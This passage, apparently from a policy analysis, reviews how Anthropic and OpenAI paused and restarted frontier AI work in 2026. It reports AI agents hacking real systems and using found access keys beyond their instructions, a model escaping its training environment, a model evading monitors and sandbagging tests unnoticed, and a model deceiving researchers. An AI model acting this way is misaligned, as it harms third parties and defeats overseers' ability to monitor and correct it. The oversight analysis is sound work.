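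These measures deal with the open connection, which was only part of the problem. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had said.

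When Anthropic recreated one incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time, so restarting Anthropic's tests is safe only if the isolation and monitoring work. Anthropic replies that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that its public products have further safeguards.

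Anthropic also searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. This search is much better evidence than its first, which had missed the January case. The UK's AI Security Institute had separately reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

### OpenAI's first pause and the finding on Astra

After the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running research tasks in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended, so outsiders could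 not question the terms of the restart beforehand.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model because of its hacking ability.

Some experts thought OpenAI should have reached this conclusion sooner. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in July that AI safety experts saw the Hugging Face breach as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI's account partly supports this view, since the agents found and exploited unknown flaws in real systems without human direction. But the agents worked as a group with a lot of computing power, and one breach does not show that a model can defeat many well-defended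 systems.

The breach would probably have met OpenAI's "cannot rule out" test if the company had already been applying it in July. OpenAI did lock away the research model mainly responsible, which reduced the immediate danger. But a broader finding in July could have brought forward the stricter controls on its other advanced models by more than two weeks.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On 18 August, it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, and on 26 August it repeated that the run was on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI explained that new safety and security requirements were in place and that it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It did not specify in that explanation which test results had been good enough.

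### The release of Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses received the model first so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems.

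OpenAI's evidence on misuse was encouraging. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower because OpenAI also uses software to detect abuse and applies stricter limits to risky accounts.

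The evidence about Astra's own behaviour was mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra was harder to monitor. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitoring software, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught.

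OpenAI replies that Astra evaded monitoring mostly when told to, and is less likely than Sol to break safety rules. That is a reasonable defence, but OpenAI was relying on monitoring to catch cases where Astra's training failed. Monitoring works less well on Astra, which is a reason for a more limited release. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution that would have been more useful before the release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on the model's safety tests, now states that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

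The public also lacked relevant information when OpenAI made its case. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident closely resembling the Hugging Face breach. Two days later, a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) alleged that the agents had evaded safeguards more widely than the company had disclosed.

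### The second pause and the cancelled model

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an internal research model escaped from its training environment and the automatic stop failed. OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer, according to WGAU's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). In one case, agents used access keys found online to collect data that turned out to be public. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again.

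The second pause was broad. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that it covered training and testing the most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

Training resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which would mean it began on the day of the escape. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so the public could not know about it for three weeks. KSL reports that OpenAI also resumed internal use of its most advanced models.

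The evidence for this restart was better than in August. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of the restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws they found and barred internet access during training. Attacking a repaired system is a much stronger test than checking that the repair is in place, though agents made by the same company may overlook the same flaws.

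Two outside testers, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disclosed on 22 October that they had also found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified this.

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned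 tasks. OpenAI therefore stopped the model before it could harm the public.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra came to be released

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it cancelled GPT-6.1. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that paying individuals, businesses and universities got access to Astra the same day. OpenAI again rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and also rated it High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

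OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, has a section on one form of deception, so the company examined a type of fault reported in GPT-6.1. The most useful evidence would be GPT-6.2's results both on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed and on tests that OpenAI had not used while training GPT-6.2.

The new tests matter because a model can learn to pass an old one while keeping the underlying fault, as Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. If a developer keeps testing new versions until one passes, a faulty version may also pass by chance. If each faulty version has a 10% chance of passing, there is about a 41% chance that at least one of five will pass.

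### Comparing the halts

The table applies the stop-use principle to the main halts. It omits Anthropic's restriction on Mythos, OpenAI's temporary suspension of staff access to its long-running model, and Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. That delay will be most useful if Anthropic is prepared to extend it when the model fails a test.

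| Who decided, and the halt | Condition met | Threshold set beforehand | What stopped | What continued | Delay from harm to halt | Evidence for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: training rollback, February | None of NIST's three; early signs of cheating | None announced | Training of Mythos Preview, with three days discarded | Other work | No known outside harm | An earlier copy of the model and changed tasks |
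| Anthropic: environment freeze, April | None of NIST's three; faulty training tasks | None announced | Changes to the main training environments | Testing and repair of environments | No outside harm known at the time | A new review of each repaired environment |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests, 23 July | Further significant harm imminent | None announced | All cybersecurity tests | Public models | About six months from the first break-in, but the same day as its discovery | Stronger isolation, live monitoring and new practices for outside testers |
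| Anthropic: higher-risk training, summer | Further significant harm possible | None announced | Higher-risk environments | Other training | Months after the first break-in | New monitoring, with some environments awaiting review |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity tests, 19 July | Significant harm occurring | None announced | The tests, then risky research tasks | Public products | About eight days from the break-in, almost eight weeks from the first signs | Separate checks of each kind of work |
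| OpenAI: two-week training pause, summer | Further significant harm possible | None announced | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Public products and some research | Began after the breach | Tighter security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: work on Astra, 7 August | Catastrophic risk that OpenAI could not rule out | Yes, the Critical threshold | Work below the new security standard | Work that met the standard | Before any known harm by Astra | Tests of safeguards and of the model's behaviour |
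| OpenAI: second training pause, September | Further significant harm possible | Partly, through the 30-minute rule for alarms | Training, tests and tool use for top models | Public products | Under three hours for the escaped model's run; five days at most for the wider pause | Attacks by OpenAI's own agents, repairs and no internet access |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Risk too high on OpenAI's own tests | Internal release tests | The planned release | Earlier models | Before release | None, as GPT-6.2 took its place |

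### Do the halts show that voluntary rules work?

The finding on Astra is the best evidence that companies can act before a model is known to have harmed anyone, as OpenAI did by applying a threshold it had published in advance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety. OpenAI says the halts were expensive and delayed its research.

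The decision on GPT-6.1 supports the same conclusion. Barez called it "great news that companies are willing to stop a release" after poor test results. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed with the decision but found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody expects a carmaker to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosure of its incidents also helped, because it led Anthropic to find its own. The victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and without the disclosure Anthropic might have continued the same tests for months.

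However, Astra is the only case in the table where a company clearly acted on its own published capability threshold. The other halts depended on staff judging a problem serious enough to justify one, and in a different month they might have judged otherwise. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about halts than about decisions to keep going. Reuters reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since July, so incidents have been far more common than halts.

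### Were the halts too narrow and too late?

Critics can fairly object that most of the summer's halts followed harm and left a great deal running. The narrow scope is easier to defend than the timing. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, which supports stopping the tests while leaving public products available. OpenAI also needed to run some models to check whether its repairs worked.

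Lateness is a more serious failing. OpenAI admits that it should have responded faster to some early signs, and that the breach "should never have occurred". It has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These changes address what went wrong in May and early July, but the September escape showed that OpenAI still could not rely on its system for stopping a run.

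In July, each company acted the same day someone recognised the danger, so better monitoring would probably have prevented more harm than a greater willingness to halt. OpenAI's restart on 8 July was a different kind of mistake, because staff had a chance to investigate but resumed too soon.

Anthropic's public position in August was also too confident. Axios reported that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic had by then stopped some of its own tests and training, and it later found the January incident and judged its models' behaviour more harshly. On 31 August it replied to calls for a slowdown by distinguishing between one company putting safety before speed, which it said it was already doing, and the whole industry slowing together. It supports an industry-wide slowdown if the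 arrangement is lawful, verifiable and effective.

### Should a company decide alone?

Several of the experts who welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 did not want OpenAI to make such decisions alone. Barez called for independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had reached its decision. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits, and complained that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". Baronchelli noted that the information released did not show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm, so outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had decided correctly.

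The companies can reply that they have let outsiders investigate. METR and Redwood published their own report on the Hugging Face breach, and the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to investigate its incidents, with wide access to records, and has allowed employees to share confidential information. However, Senator Blumenthal's letter cites reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing of its failures. Even a thorough investigation after an incident gives outsiders no power to keep a system stopped.

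In September, the US government seemed unlikely to take on that role. President Trump had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. Such tools could help companies slow down together, but would not by themselves give outsiders the authority to stop a company.

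The events of 2026 support letting a company's staff stop a system on their own but requiring outside approval to restart it, because OpenAI's judgement was weakest when it restarted. The company resumed tests on 8 July without understanding the problem, and another model escaped less than four weeks after the restart of 28 August. METR and Redwood have shown that outside testers can find flaws in OpenAI's safeguards. If OpenAI had needed their approval to resume training in October, they could have checked its repairs first.
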